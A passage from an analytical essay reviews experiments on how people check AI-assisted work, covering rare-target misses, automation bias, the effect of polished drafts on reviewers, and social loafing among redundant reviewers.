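In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that the misses were motor slips. When almost every answer is "no target", people settle into a rhythm and press the "no" key before they can stop themselves, sometimes knowing at once that they were wrong. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared.

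Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, which used harder images resembling X-rays of luggage. The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. In signal-detection terms, people could tell bags with weapons from bags without them as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a weapon, which is the criterion shift in the earlier model.

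People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, concluded that prevalence shifts two thresholds, one for calling a suspicious object a target and another for ending the search. The three causes can coexist, and their relative importance probably depends on the task. Slips explain more of the misses when the target is easy to see once the eye lands on it, while the threshold for calling an object a target matters more when targets are ambiguous.

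In document review, motor slips are a danger where approval takes one click and the next item appears immediately. An undo button would let reviewers correct many of them. Motor slips explain little about the errors missed in a memo that takes half an hour to review. A reviewer who quits early compares the first ten figures with the accounts, finds that they agree, and skips the last five, though she would truthfully say that she had checked the memo. A shifted criterion is the only one of these causes that produces just failed checks and no skipped ones.

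The people in Wolfe's experiment adjusted to rarity less than an observer who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, has no bias towards either answer at that rate, and follows the bell curves used earlier. If she aimed only to give as many correct answers as possible, she would miss about 23% of targets at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%. The misses in the experiment look careless only because in real screening a missed weapon is much worse than a needless bag search.

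Evidence from professionals is mixed. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 28% to 2% and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary workflow of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, and about 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. The clinic result is closer to real review, but prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two readings, because radiologists in a clinic also have a queue of patients, interruptions, and a reason not to recall healthy women for further tests.

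### When people learn the odds by sampling

People in all these tasks learned how rare the targets were mostly by doing the work, and the analyst learns about her tool the same way. Research on *decisions from experience* suggests that learning this way leads many people to act as though rare events were even rarer than they are.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half learned them by drawing outcomes from each gamble on a computer, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, so the certain loss is slightly better, just as paying $30 for a check is slightly better than an expected loss of $32. Of the students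 who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

The same thing happened with rare gains. When the choice was between a certain 3 and a 10% chance of 32, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with only 20% of the samplers. Sampling had therefore made people neglect the rare outcome, whether good or bad, rather than making them optimistic.

Much of this comes from small samples. The students typically made about 15 draws, or roughly seven from each gamble, and an event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that small samples explain nearly all of the effect, since most choices made sense given the outcomes each student had seen. Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent draws counted for more than early ones,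 which adds to the neglect because a rare event is usually not among the recent draws. Part of the gap may also come from the other group. People who read that an event has a small probability often give it too much weight, so 64% is not a neutral benchmark.

An analyst who has stopped checking after a run of good memos might be making this mistake, or she might have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the time. Her behaviour looks the same either way. Her manager could find out which it is by telling her the true error rate. If she judged correctly, the figure should change nothing, because she has already taken it into account. If she goes back to opening the accounts, she had underestimated the odds of an error. Simply ordering her to be more careful will waste her time if she was right, and leave her mistaken belief in place if she was wrong.

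The small-sample account also predicts that analysts using the same tool will differ in how much they check. Most will see fewer errors than the true rate implies, and a few will see several in their first week and check everything for months. The team's average could look well calibrated even if most members check too little.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

People who claim that better AI makes reviewers worse usually cite Dell'Acqua's experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, paid them their normal rate for an hour (about $40 on average), and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer in every case.

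The experiment measured how long recruiters spent on each application and how many times they clicked to open its sections. It randomly assigned them to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that was always right. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if any, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback. The main results cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

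The table gives the averages implied by the paper's main regressions. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10 and is higher for a recruiter who is right and sure of it.

| AI support | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
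| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the worse AI were correct one percentage point more often than recruiters with the better one, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). Their advantage is larger on the confidence-weighted score, where it is borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). The headline finding therefore depends on counting how sure people were. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, so he did not add the second after seeing a weak result on the first. But a manager who cares only about who gets an interview has little reason to prefer the worse AI.

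The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the worse AI than with the better one. But those with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it is hard to say that the better AI reduced their effort. The worse AI seems to have made recruiters work harder than they would have alone. Dell'Acqua's model does not predict this, because in it recruiters work hardest without AI. Perhaps recruiters look again when a recommendation seems wrong, and the worse AI made more recommendations that seemed wrong.

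AI quality had no detectable effect on how often recruiters clicked to open a section of an application, which is the closest this task comes to opening the accounts. The groups looked at about the same amount of information but spent different amounts of time thinking about it.

The paper does not report a detection rate, but its averages allow an estimate. With the better AI, recruiters went against 26 recommendations in every 100 and were right 74 times. Since the AI alone would have been right 85 times, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors, or roughly half, and spoiled about 18 of its good recommendations. The same calculation for the worse AI suggests that recruiters corrected about 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who are right 72% of the time unaided. The published averages probably do not fit together exactly, so the estimate for the better AI should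 also be treated with some caution.

The effect came mostly from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable hiring experience, the worse AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points over no AI, and the better one raised them by 1.0. Among the rest, the worse AI raised them by only 0.4 points. Dell'Acqua suggests that experts are more willing to go against the AI, which helps when it is often wrong and hurts when it is perfect. He also writes in the abstract that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. The tables give little support for this within the main task, where these recruiters' advantage over those without AI was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

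### Collins's objections

The economist's result has been repeated in a stronger form than the tables support. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In the tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI.

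Collins mainly objects to the comparison. On his reading, recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one, while the better AI alone was right 85% of the time. Recruiters using the worse AI did no better than that AI alone, and those using the better AI did eleven points worse than it did alone. He concludes that recruiters with the better AI didn't rely on it enough, and that the employer should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one.

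This point is strong for the experiment but weaker for review in general. The recruiters had only a few lines of information about each candidate, most of which the algorithm had probably already used. Reviewers who cannot check anything have to rely on their own judgement, so it is not surprising that they do worse than the machine. The analyst, however, can open the borrower's accounts and confirm that 4.1 should be 1.4.

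Collins also noticed that the instructions for the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. People read that the better AI had performed "very well", that its makers were "very pleased", and that it had made "a few" mistakes. They read that the worse one had performed "well", that its makers were pleased, and that it had made "some". Any of these differences could have affected how hard people worked. Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the numbers. He expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to. If he is right about the wording, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it less warmly. An experiment that paired each description with each algorithm would separate the effect of the wording from that of the AI's accuracy.

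A more basic limit is that the experiment tested only common errors, with AIs that were wrong 15% and 25% of the time. At the bank, where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 1.875%, it would be worth checking every memo from either AI. The experiment does not show what happens when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

The "perfect" AI comes closer to a tool that rarely errs. Recruiters were told it was right in more than 99% of cases, and the practice round was consistent with that. They still went against it on 15% of applications, clicked as often as recruiters without AI, and spent only about a second less on each application. An hour of work with a nearly flawless tool did not stop them from looking at the applications. But because the tool made no errors, we don't know what share of rare errors they would have caught.

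### Fact-checkers and confident predictions

Agarwal and colleagues measured checking more directly, by recording how long people took and whether they looked anything up. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, each shown with a prediction from GPT-4o and a link to a web search. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, some with the AI's prediction and some without. Participants earned 35 cents and better odds in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they saw the correct answer after every statement.

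When the AI rated a statement as certain to be true, participants spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Part of that difference may be because the statements rated as certain also seem to have been slightly easier for people. The second stage gives a cleaner estimate, since it compares similar statements with and without the prediction shown. When the AI put the chance of truth above 75%, showing the prediction cut the time people spent by 7 seconds (the average without it was about 48 seconds) and the share of statements for which they consulted an outside source by 10.6 percentage points. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, the reductions were 1 second and 2.9 points.

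So people do check less when the AI makes a confident prediction, but the harm to their judgement was small. The researchers estimated how accurate people's own judgement was, apart from what the AI told them. Showing the prediction lowered this accuracy by 0.3 points on statements the AI predicted to be true and by about 0.1 points overall. The only clear loss, of 2.7 points, was on statements the AI confidently predicted to be false. People may have mainly skipped searches that would have told them little.

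Dropping them was also sensible. If the AI is 97% sure, a search can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most three percentage points, which is worth about one cent in bonus and a little more in the lottery. Few people would search for 45 seconds for that. These participants could correctly calculate that checking wasn't worthwhile because the screen showed them the odds for each statement, while the students who sampled gambles and the analyst with her run of good memos had to guess the odds.

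Errors are rare among predictions close to 100%, but in this design those predictions were mixed in with many uncertain ones, and the AI was right on only 73.3% of statements overall. Participants saw it fail about once in every four statements, so they had no chance to come to expect no errors.

### Surrender to a chatbot

More recent experiments let people consult a language model that answers in prose, without giving a probability. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some could ask a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was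 right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered them.

Here the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so rare errors within the experiment cannot explain why people followed it. If anything, the result suggests that people can stop checking without first seeing a run of good answers. The rare-errors explanation could still hold if participants arrived with months of experience of chatbots that were usually right. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, which fits this possibility but does not show where the trust came from.

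Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, again a 50% error rate. These physicians' diagnostic scores averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who saw only sound recommendations. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so the lower scores were probably not due to ignorance of its failings.

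None of these experiments with language models varies the overall error rate down to a few per cent. Visual search experiments do, and the monitoring studies with a single failure come close, but their participants were looking for tools and watching gauges rather than checking AI output. The obvious way to close the gap would be to use the visual search method and have reviewers compare thousands of single AI-written figures with their sources, at error rates of 10%, 2% and 0.5%. This would be affordable because each comparison takes a few seconds. It would measure failed checks well but skipped checks badly, since hardly anyone is tempted to skip a check that takes three seconds. Finding out when the analyst stops opening the accounts would require paying people to do checks that take half an hour each.

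## Experiments on polished output

People who believe that polish hides errors tend to run together three mechanisms that make different predictions.

Polish may remove a cue, such as a garbled sentence, that would have prompted the analyst to open the accounts.

The analyst may also mistake ease of reading for truth. Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy a text or image feels to take in. Some argue that people take this ease as a sign that they have seen a claim before, and then take that familiarity as a sign that the claim is true. On this account, the analyst would believe the ratio of 4.1 because the sentence was easy to read.

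Or the wording and layout may distract her from the meaning. An analyst who is adjusting headings has less attention left for whether the borrower can carry more debt.

| Mechanism | Time spent reading polished work | Errors that polish should hide | Would a warning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cue | Shorter | Any that a careful read or a look at the source would find | Yes, because it replaces the cue |
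| Ease taken for truth | Shorter | False statements on matters the reader is unsure of, but not omissions | A little, if she realises why the text felt easy |
| Attention to wording and layout | The same or longer | Omissions and faults of reasoning | Only if it directs her to the meaning |

An analyst skips the check if she has lost her cue to make it, or if she believes the ratio because it read smoothly. If she is focused on the wording, she may open the accounts and still miss the error. Attention to wording could also make reviewers miss more errors in rough drafts, which have more typos, because a reviewer who has corrected a dozen typos may feel that she has done her job.

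### Legible type and judged truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in highly visible colours, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the faint statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clear ones significantly more often, although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

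The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and newer work casts doubt on it. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies that varied the contrast between text and background. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to read, but were no more likely to judge them true. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

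Repeating a claim has a larger and better established effect on belief than printing it clearly. A memo that gives the ratio as 4.1 in the summary, the main text and the conclusion might gain some credibility from the repetition, but a rough memo could include the figure just as often.

### Hard-to-read type and careful thinking

A related idea is that people think harder when text is difficult to read. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who read the puzzles in small grey italics solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in ordinary type. If this were generally true, rough documents would make readers more careful just by being harder to read, and polishing them would remove that benefit.

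Later experiments did not support it. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 in ordinary type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a benefit of more than 0.05 puzzles. The original result came from a single puzzle, which only 4 of the 20 students with ordinary type had solved. In a larger sample of Princeton students, half solved it. In the pooled data, people took slightly longer with the hard-to-read type (53 seconds against 50) but didn't get more answers right, so time spent reading is a poor measure of how carefully someone has thought.

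The 2007 paper also reported that hard-to-read type helped people with logic problems. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, reports that a large replication project found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that still recommends hard-to-read type for people who check AI transcripts.

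Answering misleading questions is closer to the analyst's task, because the reader has to notice that something is wrong. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, warned 32 undergraduates that some questions might be malformed, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (in the Bible, it was Noah). Of the students who read the question in clear type, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% of those who read it in a hard-to-read script.

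The same script made students worse at an ordinary question. Asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% named Switzerland when the type was clear and only 53% when it was hard to read. Across the two questions, students averaged 0.94 correct answers with clear type and 0.93 with the hard script. The script made them more doubtful, but no better at telling a sound question from a faulty one. A reviewer with the same doubts would query more wrong figures but also more correct ones. This might still be worthwhile at the bank, since a missed error does much more harm than a needless query.

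Attempts to repeat the result disagree. Meyer and colleagues put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston, without warning them about malformed questions, and 69% answered "two" in clear type against 66% in hard-to-read type. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) kept the warning and found that 92% gave the wrong answer in clear type against 69% in hard-to-read type, among 51 people (p = 0.04). Hard-to-read type might help only people who already expect faults, as reviewers should. But if one more person in the 2024 study's clear-type group had avoided the wrong answer, the p-value would have been about 0.10.

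These failures weaken the claim that people mistake ease of reading for truth, but they weaken the lost-cue explanation much less. Readers can infer carelessness from a misaligned table or a half-finished sentence, but not from faint type. They can therefore have good reason to check text with such flaws, even if difficult reading doesn't generally make people think harder.

### The Atlassian experiment

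Atlassian tested the effect of polish using the kind of draft that colleagues send one another. Its research group recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers, removed 47 whose responses looked suspicious, and asked the other 903 to review a proposal for reducing the number of IT support tickets. The researchers had planted two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the self-help website it described, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by a fall in tickets.

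Each reviewer received one of three versions at random: an unpolished draft, an AI-polished one, or an AI-polished one marked "Early Draft" with an explicit request for feedback. Reviewers then answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who sent it, and a language model coded their open-ended answers.

Reviewers of the polished draft were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan than reviewers of the unpolished one, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, even though they spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly.

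Reviewers spent longer reading the polished draft but flagged fewer flaws in it. The longer reading times count against the popular claim that people skim polished work. In their simplest forms, the lost-cue and ease-of-reading accounts predict faster reading, and only the attention account allows for slower reading.

However, the polished draft may have taken more time to review simply because it was longer and harder to read. At a reading speed 31% lower, the same text would take about 45% longer, not 62%. Unless reviewers spent the remaining time writing comments, the polished draft was probably longer, by between 12% and 24% depending on how Atlassian calculated the slowdown. Atlassian's definition of polish also includes replacing plain words with business language, and the company concludes that colleagues find an unpolished draft faster and easier to read. The polished draft was therefore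 probably less fluent, in the psychologists' sense, than the unpolished one, which makes the experiment a poor test of whether text seems more true when it is easier to read.

AI text is not always harder to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the human one more readable in only about 30% of cases. Whether polish speeds up or slows down reading seems to depend on what the tool does to the text, and the term "polished" is too broad to predict the effect.

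Another possibility is that reviewers noticed the flaws but didn't mention them. Atlassian counted a flaw as found only if the reviewer mentioned it. Reviewers were 2.5 times as likely to rate the polished draft as highly finalised, and someone who thinks a colleague has finished may feel that it is too late, or rude, to point out a gap in the plan. Reviewers were also less willing to give feedback on the polished draft, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, polish affected what reviewers reported more than what they noticed. Atlassian could have tested this by asking every reviewer at the end how the proposal would get employees to use the website.

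### What the "Early Draft" label did

Atlassian reports that the label and the request for feedback almost entirely removed the effect of polish. Reviewers were then as willing to critique the polished draft as the unpolished one. The share who saw the draft as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, still above the roughly 15% that the company's ratio implies for the unpolished version. Reviewers also did not rate the author's effort lower, as 69% rated it as high with the label and 64% without it.

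The status label helped reviewers find flaws even though the proposal's text was unchanged. This suggests that polish had made the draft look finished, so reviewers read it to understand the plan rather than to find fault with it. This is a version of the lost-cue explanation in which people read slowly but uncritically. If reviewers had missed the flaws because business language absorbed their attention, or because smooth sentences felt true, the label should not have helped much.

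The evidence for this version is not strong, because the request for feedback alone could have produced the result by encouraging people to mention flaws they would otherwise have noticed but kept quiet about. No group saw the unpolished draft with the label and the request, so we don't know whether the label and the request cancel an effect of polish or make people more critical of any draft.

The bank could not easily copy the "Early Draft" label. Reviewers learned something about a colleague's intentions from it, but the analyst already knows that her job is to approve or correct the memo. If every memo from the tool carried the same label, she could not use it to decide which ones to check.

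### Who was affected, and how far to trust the result

Polish sharply reduced flaw detection among reviewers under 30 and entry-level employees, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people aged 46 and over. Atlassian calls experience a "firewall", which is plausible for these flaws. Someone who has watched several internal websites go unused will ask how employees are supposed to find this one, however well the author writes.

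Managers also tend to be older, so the managers and the older reviewers may be largely the same people. The groups may also have been small. If each version had about 300 reviewers, split evenly among Atlassian's three age groups, a comparison within one age group would involve about 100 people per version. It would miss a real fall in detection from 50% to 39% about two times in three, so finding no effect among older reviewers is weak evidence that they are unaffected.

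More seriously, Atlassian does not report what share of reviewers flagged each flaw. A 22% fall could mean a drop from 90% to 70%, or from 10% to 8%. With about 300 people per version, a 22% fall would be distinguishable from chance only if at least a third of the reviewers of the unpolished draft had flagged the missing plan. For the 15% fall in flagging the other flaw, the share would have to be just over half. Atlassian describes the overall effect as significant, so the shares may well have been that high, but readers cannot confirm this.

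The experiment also used a single document, so its results might reflect one awkward rewrite rather than polish in general. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models made large changes to the content and meaning of human essays when revising them in response to feedback. The polished proposal contained the same two flaws, but the tool may have made website traffic sound like a more sensible measure of success. A language model also coded the reviewers' answers, and if reviewers of the polished draft phrased their criticism more tactfully, the model may have missed more of it.

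This is also company research, which Atlassian published on its own website. Independent researchers could repeat it cheaply with 20 proposals instead of one, but would need to publish the texts and the detection rates.

The experiment shows that polish can reduce criticism of a plan. But reviewers could find both flaws by thinking about the proposal, without opening a source, so even a perfect replication would not show whether polish makes people less likely to look up a ratio, which is the analyst's main problem.

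### Length, confidence and layout

Other experiments vary how an AI's answer is presented while keeping the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants, 301 across all the experiments, to estimate the probability that a language model had answered each of 40 questions correctly. In the experiments that varied presentation, some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some with a short one (34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence (about 9 words).

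Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at judging whether it was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare statement. Guessing would give 50%. The explanations seem to have given people no information they could use.

This supports the general worry about presentation, but none of the three mechanisms clearly explains it. A 115-word explanation is not easier to read than a nine-word sentence, so ease of reading cannot account for the result. More likely, people took a long explanation as a sign that the model knew the subject. Most participants had no way to test that impression. The multiple-choice questions were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, and people answering the trivia questions were told not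 to look up the answers. The experiments therefore measured how much people believed the answers without checking them. They also used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and explanations from newer models may help readers more.

People who evaluate AI answers more formally respond to similar features. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed some factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of outputs and found that annotators preferred more assertive ones, and that assertiveness skewed their judgement of errors. A confident tone differs from clean formatting, but the analyst's memo has both.

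People may also change polished text less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors editing scientific abstracts made smaller changes to AI-generated ones than to human-written ones. The average difference was about 63 characters, or roughly ten words. The AI-generated abstracts may have needed less work, so smaller edits are evidence of missed errors only if the researchers know how many errors there were.

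Tidy presentation sometimes helps reviewers. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in data analyses by an AI tool. In one task, the tool was supposed to find the best price in a range but had evaluated only one. Eight of nine people spotted this when the response set out the tool's steps in a clear format, compared with five of ten in an earlier study without the format. The groups were very small, however, and only four of nine people spotted the flaw when the response also listed alternative methods. For the other flaws, formatting made no substantial difference.

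Still, the pricing example shows that layout can direct attention to the meaning as well as away from it. A memo that printed the operating profit and the interest bill beside the ratio would look more professional than one that gave only the ratio, and would make the error of 4.1 easier to see. Formatting is a concern when it makes work look finished without showing how the author reached the result.

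For code, the evidence on presentation mostly concerns trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) gave 34 participants AI reviews of real code changes, with a detailed explanation, feedback alone, or no explanation. The amount of explanation significantly changed how much participants trusted the reviews and how often they agreed with them. Agreeing more often helps only when the AI is right, so agreement alone cannot show whether explanations help people find errors.

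*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids that problem. The researchers present a model's reasoning in several formats, with and without a planted error, and participants pick the step with the error or answer that there is none, so the researchers can count false alarms as well as misses. Without counting false alarms, they could not tell a format that improves people's judgement from one that only makes them suspicious, as the hard-to-read script did with the question about Switzerland.

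### When polish was a sign of care

Calling reliance on polish a bias is a little unfair to reviewers, because before anyone could generate clean prose in seconds, a well-presented document was some evidence that its author had taken care over it, and perhaps over the facts too. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses AI agents that do research, points out that polished writing in an academic paper at least suggested that the author had spent time on the presentation, and that this signal vanishes when every manuscript looks professional.

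Suppose that 70% of the memos at the bank used to be careful work, and that 90% of the careful memos and 30% of the careless ones were polished. A polished memo then had an 87.5% chance of being careful, and a rough one only 25%, so the analyst was right to spend more time on the rough ones. If a tool now polishes everything and authors take as much care as before, a polished memo has only a 70% chance of being careful. An analyst who still assumes 87.5%, which was accurate for years, now overestimates how many polished memos are careful.

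*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that polished writing used to be a sign of quality. Across three archives of research manuscripts, papers written without language models were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if their writing was more complex. Among papers written with the help of language models, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Complexity and publication are only rough measures of polish and quality, respectively, but the reversal suggests that readers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of good work.

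The paper concludes that complex language from these models often disguises weak research, but it measures quality by whether reviewers and editors accepted the papers. If they accepted fewer of these papers, the language did not hide the weakness from them very well. They may have judged the research separately from the prose, or recognised the style and marked the papers down for it. Either way, expert readers with time to read closely seem harder to mislead than the people in most of these experiments.

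Some reviewers already judge work by whether an AI wrote it rather than by its polish. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey on code review, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. This cue could help reviewers who receive both kinds of work, if authors disclose which is which. It cannot help the analyst choose which memos to check, because the same tool drafts all of them.

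## Experiments on layered review

Even if each of the bank's three signers checks less because of the others, as the layered-review explanation holds, the extra signatures may be worth having. A second reviewer who relaxes gives the bank less than it pays for, but adding her does harm only if the two reviewers together find fewer errors than one would alone. If a lone reviewer finds 80% of errors, as in the earlier examples, that happens only when each of the two finds less than about 55%.

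### Ropes and shouting

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins introduced the term in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). They started from an old experiment by Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, in which one person pulled a rope with an average force of 63 kg, while eight people pulled with 248 kg, about half the sum of their solo efforts. The shortfall does not prove that anyone slacked, because eight people may pull at slightly different moments or in different directions.

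To rule this out, they blindfolded male students, played recorded shouting over headphones, and asked them to shout as loudly as they could. On some trials, a student believed others were shouting with him when he was alone. Students who thought one other person was shouting produced 82% as much sound as when they knew they were alone, and those who thought five others were shouting produced 74%.

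Adding a second reviewer would still help if both loafed on this scale. If each reviewer's detection rate fell in the same proportion, from 80% to about 66%, the two would together find 88% of the errors. But reviewers may have more reason to loaf than shouters, because every shout adds to the noise, while finding an error that a colleague has already found adds nothing.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) lists the conditions that encourage loafing, drawing partly on a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when their partner does well, and when their work only duplicates their partner's. Without those conditions, loafing can disappear, and people sometimes try harder than they would alone to make up for a weak partner.

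The bank's procedure meets most of the conditions for social loafing. The signatures show who approved a memo but not who looked at the accounts, and a second check of the same ratio duplicates the first.

### Two people watching one system

An earlier study, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), provides the result that most favours the layered-review explanation. Participants monitored an automated process and cross-checked its work while doing other tasks. Some cross-checked alone and others shared the cross-checking with a partner. Partners who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even together, they found no more failures than one person did. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more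 failures than a single person did.

Without individual feedback, then, adding a second person neither helped nor hurt. Loafing may not be the only reason. If partners miss failures independently, a 25% fall in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone finds about 89% of failures. If someone working alone finds 60%, each partner would find 45%, and together they would find about 70%. So unless people working alone were very good at this task, the partners probably missed many of the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit.

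Two related experiments support the same conclusion. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people who shared the monitoring cross-checked less and missed more failures, and that the effect was weaker when they expected feedback. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey), 36 people did tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. The total number of cross-checks by two partners did not differ significantly from the number by one person, though so small an experiment could easily miss a real difference. The researchers in all of these studies recorded whether people made the checks, so they could tell that people skipped some.

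In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews and individuals were equally prone to error on a simulated flight. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

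If the second person's misses had been independent of the first's, crews would have missed less than half as many unannounced events as individuals. The experiment was large enough that a difference of that size would very likely have shown up. The crews therefore did worse than two independent people would have, but not detectably worse than one person.

However, the researchers also gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment did not test loafing alone. A co-pilot who missed a gauge may have been busy rather than relying on the pilot.

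### One inspector after another

The signers at the bank work one after another. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested this arrangement with a task modelled on mammography. Participants searched for the letter E among Fs in 320 blurred images, one in ten of which contained an E. They had to sharpen small areas with the mouse, so the computer recorded where they looked and for how long. Some worked alone, and the rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. In fact, their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

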